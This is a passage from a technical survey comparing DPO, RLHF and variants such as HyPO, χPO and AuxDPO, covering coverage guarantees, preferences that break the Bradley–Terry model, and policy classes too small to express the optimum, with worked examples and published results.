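Song and colleagues derive a remedy from their proof. RLHF has the better guarantee because its divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β, so DPO would have the same guarantee if it were restricted to policies within that bound. Checking every policy is impossible, so they add a penalty on the divergence, with weight λ. The result is HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), the method from the previous section. At each step, the current policy generates two new responses to each prompt, and the training code uses their log-ratios to estimate the reverse KL.

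On Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset), HyPO's advantage over DPO also held for a larger model, with three runs per method:

| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reward-model score | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

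HyPO penalises divergence, so its lower divergence is expected and the win rates are the better test. The gain is clearer for the larger model, where the standard deviations are 0.4 points for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data instead of one, HyPO also stayed closer to π_ref than DPO did. Both methods used β = 0.05 on this task. DPO with a larger β might also have stayed closer, so the experiment does not show that fresh samples are necessary for this improvement.

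The results on general chat are harder to interpret because HyPO also penalised long responses in this experiment, which could account for part of its advantage over DPO. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4 for DPO and 26.0 for the starting model. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. One pass through the chat data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO, although Song and colleagues describe HyPO as keeping DPO's computational efficiency.

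### Whether the KL penalty is itself too weak

HyPO brings DPO closer to RLHF by measuring the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy being trained. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is wrong for both methods because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. They also judge a policy by its expected true reward, with no penalty, and treat regularisation only as a way to avoid errors in the learned reward.

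One way to measure a policy's coverage is to average π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. Ideally, a training method's guarantee would depend only on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, which is called single-policy coverage. The trained policy should then be nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, however badly they cover others. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy under consideration.

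Their alternative replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average ratio above up to a constant and a factor of two. Giving the fifty-token reply 8 per cent of the probability produces a KL divergence of about 9, but an average ratio of more than 10⁴⁷. Huang and colleagues also prove that the chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward error measured on π_ref can grow under another policy. The penalty therefore rises with the possible error, which discourages large increases in the probability of responses on which the method has little data.

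The resulting algorithm, χPO, keeps the form of the DPO loss. With z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO uses β log z as the implicit reward, and χPO uses

β · (z + log z).

χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards. It keeps the logarithm because, with a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can give some responses exactly zero probability, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy. If true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the ideal χPO policy makes no response more than 1 + R_max/β times as likely as π_ref does. For RLHF the limit is e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for RLHF.

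Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n labelled pairs sampled from π_ref. For n = 10, the reference probabilities are 50 per cent for a₀, 5 per cent each for a₁ and a₂, and 40 per cent for a₃. The reward of a₀ is ½ and that of a₃ is 0. One of a₁ and a₂ has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner has to find out which. Suppose the better one is a₁. About 12 per cent of the time, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in any of the ten pairs. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. For β = 0.1, the formulas then give these policies:

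| Policy | a₀ | a₂ (overrated) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO or two-stage RLHF | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

No method could reliably find a₁ from such data, but χPO does better than the reference policy by giving a₀ more often. The other two methods do much worse. Raising β limits the harm from errors in the learned reward, but it also keeps their policies close to π_ref when that reward is right. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no value of β works well for DPO.

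This failure affects DPO and RLHF equally, because they choose between the same two reward functions, apply the KL penalty and return the same policy. The rewards are bounded here, so bounding them is not enough to protect RLHF. χPO does not restore the equivalence, because its optimum differs from that of KL-regularised RLHF even with unlimited data. For example, suppose π_ref gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. χPO's optimal policy then gives the better response 62 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for RLHF's.

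On TL;DR summaries with a model of 1 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues found a large advantage for χPO only when training was long or β was small:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

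The first row uses a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the variation between runs. The other rows show that χPO tolerates poor settings much better, which is useful to developers who lack the resources to tune them. However, the same β imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, so these rows compare a well-regularised method with a barely regularised one. Choosing β for χPO is also not straightforward, because the theoretically best value depends on the unknown coverage of the policy one wants to match.

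### When preferred and rejected responses both lose probability

Several researchers have found that DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data less likely. This can happen even when DPO generalises correctly, as in the synthetic test with 100 responses. At the ideal optimum, every response whose true reward is below β log Z(x) becomes less likely, and this can include a preferred response if it was only compared with a worse one.

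Song and colleagues give an example in which the fall in probability is an improvement. Three responses have the feature values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). π_ref gives each a probability of one third, and people compare only the first two. Each response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the first response the best and raise its probability. The example works as described if the weights are swapped. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, so the best response is the third, which nobody compared.

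Comparisons of the first two responses show that the second has a reward 4.5 higher than the first. A model that can express only linear rewards must also assign the third response a reward 4.5 higher than the second. At β = 1, the DPO policy then produces the third response 98.9 per cent of the time, the second 1.1 per cent and the first 0.01 per cent. Both compared responses have become much rarer, yet the policy is optimal. Two-stage RLHF with a linear reward model would return the same policy.

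In the four-response example from Huang and colleagues, DPO also makes every response in the dataset less likely, including the best one, a₀, which falls from 50 to 6 per cent. The probability these responses lose goes to a₂, which is worthless. In both examples the model extrapolates from compared responses to an uncompared one, but the extrapolation is right only in the first. The training log-probabilities look alike in the two cases, so a developer would have to examine what the model generates to tell them apart. χPO raises the probability of a₀ in the same situation, because its stronger penalty limits how much a₂ can gain.

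### Comparisons of online and offline training

An online method trains on responses that the current policy generates, while an offline method uses a fixed dataset. PPO is online in this sense, although its reward model is usually trained on fixed data. If poor coverage holds DPO back, online methods should do better, and several experiments have found that they do. Song and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly saw online methods outperform offline ones and, after testing a range of explanations, concluded that sampling from the current policy was indispensable. Song and colleagues also report that Tajwar and colleagues (2024) got the best results by combining such sampling with contrastive losses like DPO's.

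A later paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller difference between methods trained from the same reference policy. On TL;DR, with 1-billion-parameter models, online PPO with a KL penalty won 40.2 per cent of comparisons against human-written summaries, DPO won 38.8 per cent, and the paper's own implementation of χPO won 39.2 per cent. On film reviews, where the same classifier labelled the pairs and measured the result, DPO scored 95.0, χPO 92.8 and PPO 91.8.

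The same experiments show why divergence from π_ref is an unreliable sign of failure. Without a KL penalty, PPO reached a divergence of 193 and its win rate fell to 7.2 per cent. Xu, Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, lowering its scores for the responses it ranked highest among 64 samples while still fitting it to the human preferences. With this reward model and no KL penalty, PPO reached a divergence of 114 and a win rate of 40.8 per cent. A policy can therefore move far from π_ref without harm if the reward model does not overrate the responses the policy produces there.

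None of these comparisons isolates the effect of coverage. PPO differs from DPO in having a separate reward model, scores that developers can clip, a KL penalty on fresh samples and a different optimiser, any of which could explain a gap. HyPO differs from DPO in fewer ways and performed better, but it still fell short of PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model may generalise better.

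Fresh samples do not guarantee good coverage either, even when people label them. Xie and colleagues study online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, collects labels and retrains. They construct a problem with two responses in which π_ref rarely gives the better one, and the policy cannot learn that this response is better until it has sampled it. With a probability that does not shrink as β does, every policy online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the maximum of J for up to ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. Offline DPO and PPO fail in the same way, so Xie and colleagues add a bonus that encourages the policy to try responses it would otherwise seldom give.

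A direct test of coverage would keep the algorithm fixed and change which responses the comparisons include. If coverage explains the gap, DPO should catch up with PPO as the comparisons include more of the responses the trained policies produce. Researchers can check coverage for the responses they sample, but they cannot measure C_glo because it depends on the least likely of all possible responses.

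## Preferences that no single reward explains

The Bradley–Terry model fails when no set of rewards reproduces the win rates in people's choices. There is then no true reward r*, so DPO and RLHF cannot share an ideal optimum in the sense used so far. DPO and two-stage RLHF can still return exactly the same policy, but that policy may not match what people prefer.

### Why the two methods still agree

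The population loss on a pair is still H(p) + KL(p ‖ q) when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. If no reward makes the predicted win rate q equal to the true rate p on every pair, minimising the loss gives the reward whose predictions are closest to the true win rates on average. Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a projection onto the Bradley–Terry family, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it.

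When π_ref has full support, a tabular policy can have any implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO and an unrestricted reward model can therefore make the same predictions. If the comparisons are connected and every win rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one set of reward differences minimises the loss, and both methods find it. Maximising J with the fitted reward and the same β then gives the DPO policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make this argument in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for a population whose members have different preferences.

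### A cycle and a consistent ordering

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time, and people compare the three pairs equally often. Each response wins 70 per cent of the time against one opponent and 30 per cent against the other, so it wins half its comparisons overall. Equal rewards reproduce these overall win rates and minimise the loss. A reward model therefore scores all three responses the same, and maximising J returns π_ref. DPO also returns π_ref, whatever the value of β. The DPO loss stays at its starting value of 0.693, although a predictor that fitted a separate probability to each pair would reach 0.611.

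Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80 per cent of the time. Those are odds of 4 to 1, so given the first two rates, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C at 16 to 1, or 94 per cent of the time. If each pair is sampled equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit preserves the order but matches none of the win rates, predicting 72.5 per cent for each neighbouring pair and 87.5 per cent for A over C. If β is also 1 and π_ref is uniform, both methods give A, B and C probabilities of 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09.

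The fitted rewards can also put responses in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues note that when the two responses in each pair are sampled independently, these rewards rank responses by average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, and B beats C 99 per cent of the time. A beats each of the others more often than not, but its average win rate is 51 per cent and B's is 74. If all three are sampled equally often, β = 1 and π_ref is uniform, DPO and two-stage RLHF both give B a probability of 58 per cent and A only 29.

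### Measuring the misfit

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from Bradley–Terry. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′. For any three responses, the curl is

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

If the log-odds are differences between rewards, each reward appears in the curl once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. The triangle-curl, 𝓘, is the average squared curl over prompts and three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the pairs.

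Wills and colleagues prove that, if the log-odds are finite and have a finite mean square, 𝓘 is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, apart from cases with probability zero. The less obvious direction, that preferences follow Bradley–Terry if 𝓘 is zero, has a short proof when every curl is zero. We can pick any response y₀ and define the reward of y as f(y, y₀). The curl of y, y′ and y₀ is zero, so f(y, y′) equals the reward of y minus the reward of y′.

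They also relate 𝓘 to the excess loss, the amount by which the best available policy exceeds the loss of a perfect predictor. If the policy class can express any reward, then

δ² · 𝓘 / 6 ≤ lowest excess loss ≤ 𝓘 / 24.

The lower bound requires all true and predicted win rates to lie between δ and 1 − δ. The upper bound comes from fitting reward differences to the log-odds by least squares. The residual has a mean square of 𝓘/3, and the excess loss is at most one eighth of that because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4.

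With three equally likely responses, only two triples in nine contain all three, and the rest have a curl of zero. The bounds for the two examples are then:

| | 70 per cent cycle | 80 per cent ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the curl | 3 log(7/3) ≈ 2.54 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Triangle-curl, 𝓘 | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Lower bound on excess loss | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Actual excess loss | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| Upper bound on excess loss | 0.060 | 0.018 |

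The lower bounds use δ = 0.3 for the cycle and δ = 0.125 for the ordering, about the largest values that still allow the best fit. The actual figures include the one draw in three that pairs a response with itself and adds no error. The cycle's excess is therefore 0.055 here, compared with 0.082 over pairs of different responses.

For a restricted class, the upper bound has an extra term for how well the class approximates the best least-squares reward. Wills and colleagues show that for standard neural networks this term shrinks towards zero as the network grows, while 𝓘/24 stays the same because it depends only on the preferences and the sampling. If the network's scores are bounded and win rates stay away from 0 and 1, the lower bound also holds at every network size. A bigger model therefore cannot remove the error, in DPO or in a reward model. (Misfit caused by too small a policy class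 is a separate problem, which arises even when preferences do follow Bradley–Terry.)

A positive triangle-curl does not measure how much harm the misfit does. In the 80 per cent ordering, the fitted policy still predicts the favourite in every pair. In the cycle, it predicts a tie every time, which agrees with 50 per cent of judgements if a tie counts as half right. Predicting the favourite in every pair would agree with 70 per cent. Ranking the responses A, B, C would agree with 57 per cent, because it gets two of the three pairs right. The ties still have a lower logistic loss than the ranking, because the loss heavily penalises the pair that the ranking gets wrong.

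### The answer depends on which pairs people compare

Under Bradley–Terry, how often each pair is compared does not affect the ideal optimum, because π* fits every pair exactly. When some error is unavoidable, these frequencies determine how it is spread across the pairs. In the 70 per cent cycle, suppose people compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs. With β = 1 and a uniform π_ref, both methods now give A a probability of 39 per cent, C 33 and B 28, although nobody's preferences have changed. Doubling the comparisons for a different pair would have put a different response first.

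Suppose instead that nobody compares C with A. The remaining win rates fit a reward perfectly, and both methods return (0.62, 0.27, 0.11) with a loss of 0.611, the lowest possible. The cycle can't be detected from this data because that requires comparisons that form a closed loop. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no such loops, so a good fit to it is weak evidence that Bradley–Terry holds for the prompt's other responses. Developers can test for curl only by comparing every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, several times each.

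Pukdee and colleagues suggest looking at how the pairs were made. Bradley–Terry fits whenever the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, as in SPIN. They also prove that any Bradley–Terry preferences can come from some process of this kind. Writing the winner by editing the loser violates independence, and they treat strong violations as a sign that Bradley–Terry may not fit. But it can still fit in such cases. If each edited response is compared only with its original, the comparisons contain no loops, and some reward fits them exactly as long as no win rate is 0 or 1.

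More labels give a more precise estimate of the best compromise, as in the earlier synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, but which compromise is best depends on how the data are sampled.

This dependence matters more when developers train in rounds and take new pairs from the latest policy. Suppose a policy in the 70 per cent cycle gives A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each. Most comparisons in the data then involve A. Because C beats A, the next policy, trained with β = 1 and a uniform π_ref, gives C most often, 45 per cent of the time. If that policy supplies the next pairs, B gains because it beats C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves for IPO that such loops can oscillate indefinitely when preferences are cyclic, updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. It reports similar behaviour for DPO and identifies settings in which the loop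 converges.

### Pooling people who disagree

Preferences of this kind can arise even when everyone is rational. If four people in five rank the responses A, B, C and the fifth ranks them C, B, A, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a pooled win rate of 80 per cent, as in the consistent ordering above.

Pooling can also create a cycle. If one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this paradox, which goes back to Condorcet, to show that even three labellers can have pooled preferences that no reward model can represent, including models much more flexible than Bradley–Terry. Consistent rankings can't produce a three-way cycle stronger than two to one, because each ranking agrees with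 at most two of the three steps, so the pooled win rates add up to at most 2. The 70 per cent cycle adds up to 2.1, so at least some people in it would have to be inconsistent, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different standards.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from giving the same features to responses that people distinguish. The agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no reward can reproduce, even at the level of detail the features allow. They bound the agreement cost from below by a weighted average of squared curls, and prove a similar result for DPO.

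In their example, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. If A and C have the same features, they must receive the same reward, even though people prefer C. The pooled win rate of A and C against B is one half, so no cycle remains and the agreement cost is zero. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss disappears but the cycle returns. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and rankings of sushi, richer features lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost.

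Dong and colleagues also report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that the richest representation can be a poor choice, but their decomposition does not support this for exact minimisers. A reward model can ignore extra features, so adding them cannot raise its lowest possible loss. In the two-to-one cycle, the total is the same with or without the extra features, because the best policy predicts a tie on every pair in both cases. Any rise in the measured total must come from imperfect fitting, estimation error or limits placed on the rewards.

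### When the fitted reward is not the average of what people want

Pooling causes another problem, even when Bradley–Terry fits the pooled data perfectly. Gölz and colleagues give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a sensitivity k multiplies the utility difference. The goal is a policy with high average utility across people.

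Suppose k is 4.6, so that someone with the largest possible preference picks the better response 99 per cent of the time. About 19 per cent of people value A at 1 and B at 0. The other 81 per cent value A at 0 and B at 0.1, so they pick B only 61 per cent of the time. The pooled win rate is 50 per cent, so DPO and two-stage RLHF both return π_ref, although A's average utility is 2.3 times B's. With only two responses, the curl is zero and a reward fits exactly, but that reward is not average utility. Each person who prefers A has a preference ten times as strong as each person who prefers B, but moves the win rate by less than ten times as much, because a choice probability cannot exceed 1.

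More comparisons would not help, since swapping the labels A and B produces the same data. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a general limit using distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves. When each person provides one comparison, and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.34 for k = 4.6. If nothing ties the policy to π_ref and the responses in each pair are sampled independently, the worst case for RLHF and DPO lies between 2.34 and 5.5.

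A limit on the KL divergence from π_ref can make the worst case much worse. In one construction, nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 1/k and B at 0, while a small minority values only B. Most comparisons involve C, which usually beats both A and B, but B loses slightly less often because the minority nearly always picks B. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A. Since π_ref almost never produces C, the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B, and both methods choose B. With the group sizes in the proof, A's average utility is about 2.2 times B's at k = 4.6, and about 220 times at k = 10.

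The damage in this example depends on people being very sensitive to differences in utility and on the pairs coming from a distribution very unlike π_ref. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when that distribution matches π_ref. They show that the distortion can be unbounded for any k if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

### Objectives defined on preferences

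The misfit comes from summarising preferences in one reward, so an alternative is to define the objective directly on win rates. IPO uses the average win rate against a fixed distribution, so its optimum still depends on that distribution. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead defines the optimal policy as one that no permitted alternative beats more than half the time. Without a KL limit, this policy gives each response a third of the probability in the 70 per cent cycle, and always returns A in the example where A beats both rivals 51 per cent of the time.

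With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the NLHF policy depends on the win rates but not on how often people compared each pair. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the formula above, whatever the reference policy, KL limit or sampling, so no method can guarantee lower distortion when each person gives one comparison. Their analysis treats each prompt separately and lets the policy be any distribution within the KL limit, so it does not cover generalisation between prompts.

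## A policy with too few parameters to express the optimum

Even when comparisons are unlimited, preferences follow Bradley–Terry and π_ref has full support, DPO and RLHF can disagree if the policy class does not contain π*, the policy that maximises J under the true reward. A tabular policy can always express π*, but a language model may not be able to. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible fifty-token responses, so a model with 8 billion parameters cannot set the probability of each one independently.

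### Two ways of getting close to π*

For any policy, J equals β log Z(x) minus β times the reverse KL divergence from that policy to π*. If the policy class does not contain π*, RLHF with the true reward therefore returns the policy in the class with the smallest reverse KL divergence to π*. DPO's change of variables does not apply to that policy, because the change of variables inverts the formula for the unrestricted optimum.

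As Gopalan and colleagues put it, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. It picks the implicit reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. If the policy class contains π*, DPO and RLHF can both reduce their error to zero, and they agree. Otherwise they trade off errors differently, because RLHF's reverse KL weights each response by the policy's own probability for it, while the DPO loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

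If π_ref is in the policy class, RLHF with the true reward is guaranteed to return a policy with at least the expected reward of π_ref. DPO lacks this guarantee. RLHF has it because any policy with a lower expected reward than π_ref would also score lower on J.

### An example with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how DPO can lower the expected reward. Three responses, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and π_ref gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to

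e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

At θ = 0, the policy equals the reference policy. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of θ raises the odds of both A and B relative to C, although both have higher rewards.

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0. The true rewards relative to C are 1, 2 and 0, so no value of θ fits them all. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits the difference between their rewards and sets βθ close to 1, so θ is close to 1/β. This also makes B, the best response, less likely. At β = 10 the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. The fall is small because a large β keeps every policy close to the reference. At β = 1 the expected reward would be 1.85.

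RLHF with the true reward moves θ in the opposite direction. For small θ, the expected reward is about 2 − θ/3 and the KL divergence is about θ²/3, so J is highest near θ = −1/(2β). At β = 10, this raises the expected reward to about 2.02.

The example assumes that labels are unlimited and the loss is minimised exactly, so neither scarce data nor incomplete training can explain DPO's result. Coverage is also good, because no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as π_ref does. Song and colleagues' coverage bound does not help here, because it assumes that the implicit reward is nearly right.

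### What happens with equal pair counts

Gopalan and colleagues note that other comparison frequencies would lead DPO to the desired result. They do not work out the case of equal frequencies, which matters because their own set-up draws both responses in a pair from π_ref, and a uniform π_ref would make the three pairs equally common.

The calculation is short. Setting the derivative of the population loss to zero gives

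tanh(βθ/2) + tanh(βθ) = −0.612,

so βθ is about −0.43. DPO then moves in the same direction as RLHF and about 85 per cent as far as −1/(2β). The figures below, for β = 10, follow from the loss and from J, not from an experiment:

| Method | θ | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, only A against C | 0.100 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
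| DPO, only A against B | −0.050 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| DPO, only B against C | −0.200 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 2.018 | 2.009 |

When all three pairs are compared equally often, DPO achieves almost the same J as RLHF. Training only on comparisons of B with C gives the highest expected reward but a lower J than no training, because the policy moves about four times too far. DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction only if comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65 per cent of the total, assuming the other two pairs share the rest equally.

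A result by Shi and colleagues explains why equal counts work so well here. They show that a small step that raises J also reduces the average squared error in reward differences on pairs that the current policy generates. When β is large, the policy stays near π_ref, so pairs from π_ref are distributed almost like pairs from the policy itself. The logistic loss also resembles a squared error when reward gaps are small. If DPO used a squared error in this example, equal counts would put θ at exactly −1/(2β).

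RLHF and DPO agree less closely when β is small. At β = 1, RLHF sets θ to about −1.0, while DPO with equal counts sets it to −0.43. Their J values are 2.15 and 2.11. The RLHF policy now gives B two thirds of the probability, so pairs drawn from a uniform distribution no longer have the right weights.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It relies on the fact that, for large β, some changes in the reward have no effect on the policy that RLHF returns. In the example, the policy can only trade A against B, so adding the same amount to the rewards of both leaves θ unchanged to a first approximation. The true rewards, measured from C, split into two parts:

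(1, 2, 0) = −½ · (1, −1, 0) + 1½ · (1, 1, 0).

Only the first part affects the RLHF solution, giving βθ = −½. DPO fits the sum of both parts using θ alone, so the second part distorts its estimate of θ.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response and learns the offsets together with the policy. It allows only offsets that would not change the RLHF solution. In the example, offsets of 1½ for A and B and 0 for C let the model reproduce every win rate at βθ = −½, however often each pair appears. The comparisons must still be connected. If people compared only A with C, a larger offset could make up for a smaller θ, and the data would not determine either one.

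For a language model, AuxDPO learns one offset for each response in the dataset. Under the restriction, the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, each multiplied by that response's offset, must sum to zero. Gopalan and colleagues do not discuss a difficulty this creates for large models. A large model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so these gradients may well be linearly independent. Only offsets of zero would then meet the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. Large models can have nonzero offsets because the practical version replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch.

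The measured gains are nevertheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs. In one setting they trained on part of the benchmark itself, and in the other on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO ranked the better response first more often than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. They also scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated on MMLU-Pro:

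| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

Gopalan and colleagues also varied how many parameters they trained. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory predicts for a policy that can represent only a limited range of distributions. But the gains in the table come from training the whole model, where a shortage of parameters should matter least. The language-model experiments also leave out two-stage RLHF, so they do not test whether AuxDPO brings the policy closer to the one RLHF would produce.

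### Reward models with the same limits as the policy

So far we have assumed that RLHF uses the true reward, but two-stage RLHF has to fit a reward model. If that model has the same limits as the policy, DPO and RLHF agree again. Suppose the reward model in the example can only assign rewards of γ, −γ and 0 to A, B and C respectively. With nearly all comparisons between A and C, the best fit is γ = 1. Maximising J with those rewards gives θ = 1/β, the same wrong answer as DPO.

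If the reward models can express the implicit rewards of the available policies and no others, fitting a reward model is the same problem as minimising the DPO loss, so the fitted reward is the implicit reward of the DPO policy. Maximising J with that reward then returns the DPO policy, because every policy maximises J for its own implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues describe this as a case of the standard fact that maximum likelihood gives the same answer however one parameterises the model.

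Their theorem with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy overall. They need this assumption because they define a policy's reward as its log-probability, without dividing by π_ref. Shi and colleagues use the log-ratio instead, so they can drop the assumption. The two policies are then the same even when neither class contains the truth, as in the example above.

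### Which method wins when a class is too small

Shi and colleagues work through the other combinations for unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure each policy by J under the true reward:

| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains π* | Both methods return π* |
| Contains the true reward | Too small | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
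| Too small | Contains π* | DPO returns π*, and RLHF can do worse |
| Too small | Too small, with the same limits | Both return the same policy |
| Too small | Too small, with one class inside the other | Either can win |

Their example for the second row uses the same policy family as Gopalan and colleagues', but with rewards of 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The unrestricted optimum raises the probabilities of A and B equally, which this family cannot do. The preference data are symmetric between A and B, so the DPO loss is lowest at θ = 0 for every β, and DPO returns the reference policy. RLHF can avoid C by giving nearly all the probability to either A or B. At β = 0.1 it scores about 0.89 on J, compared with 0.67 for DPO and 0.96 for the unrestricted optimum. DPO's disadvantage disappears when β is one third or more, because the KL penalty then keeps RLHF at the reference policy too.

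For the third row, Shi and colleagues put the same limit on the reward model and let the policy be any distribution. Under this limit, C's reward must be the average of A's and B's, so the best fit gives all three the same reward. RLHF then returns π_ref, and DPO returns π*. At β = 0.1, RLHF scores 0.67 and DPO scores 0.96.

When the reward class and the policy class are both too small, the method with the larger class does not always produce the better policy. In one construction, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly scores B below C. RLHF with this reward scores 0.73 and DPO scores 0.67, although the policy class is larger. RLHF wins by luck, since the reward model learns nothing from the data. In another construction, the reward class is larger, but DPO wins by only about 0.000005. These examples rule out a general ordering of the two methods, but they are little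 evidence of which is usually better.

Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, does not always improve on ordinary DPO. In one numerical example by Shi and colleagues, where the policy class was too small, both methods stopped at the same suboptimal policy, even when online DPO used a sampling scheme designed to imitate the gradient of J. In another example, where the reward and policy classes had the same limits, online DPO did better than both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

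To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. With the true reward and a weakened policy, RLHF did better than online DPO. It did worse when only the reward model was weakened, and when both were. The results match the table, but freezing layers may also make a model harder to train, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of limiting what each model can express.

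Shi and colleagues also use the third row to explain why DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment, where the reward model was fairly weak. It can only be a partial explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward.

### Why a policy can be harder to learn than a reward

A reward model usually starts from the same network as the policy, with a new output layer that gives one score for the whole response. The two can still have different limits, because the policy generates text one token at a time and its implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. To choose a token well, the policy has to account for everything that could follow.

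Shi and colleagues express this with a recursive formula. At each step, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a token by exp(q/β), where q is a value for the token. For the last token, q is the reward of the whole response. For an earlier token, it is

q = β log( average of exp(q_next/β) ),

where the average runs over the next token as π_ref would choose it.

Suppose responses have two tokens, the reward is 1 if the second token is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. The reference policy starts with "well" or "so" equally often. It continues with "yes" 90 per cent of the time after "well" and 10 per cent of the time after "so". A reward model only has to learn to check the second token. The optimal policy must also start with "well" 68 per cent of the time, although the first token doesn't affect the reward. That figure depends on how often π_ref says "yes" after each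 first token, so the policy has to learn about the reference model as well as people's preferences.

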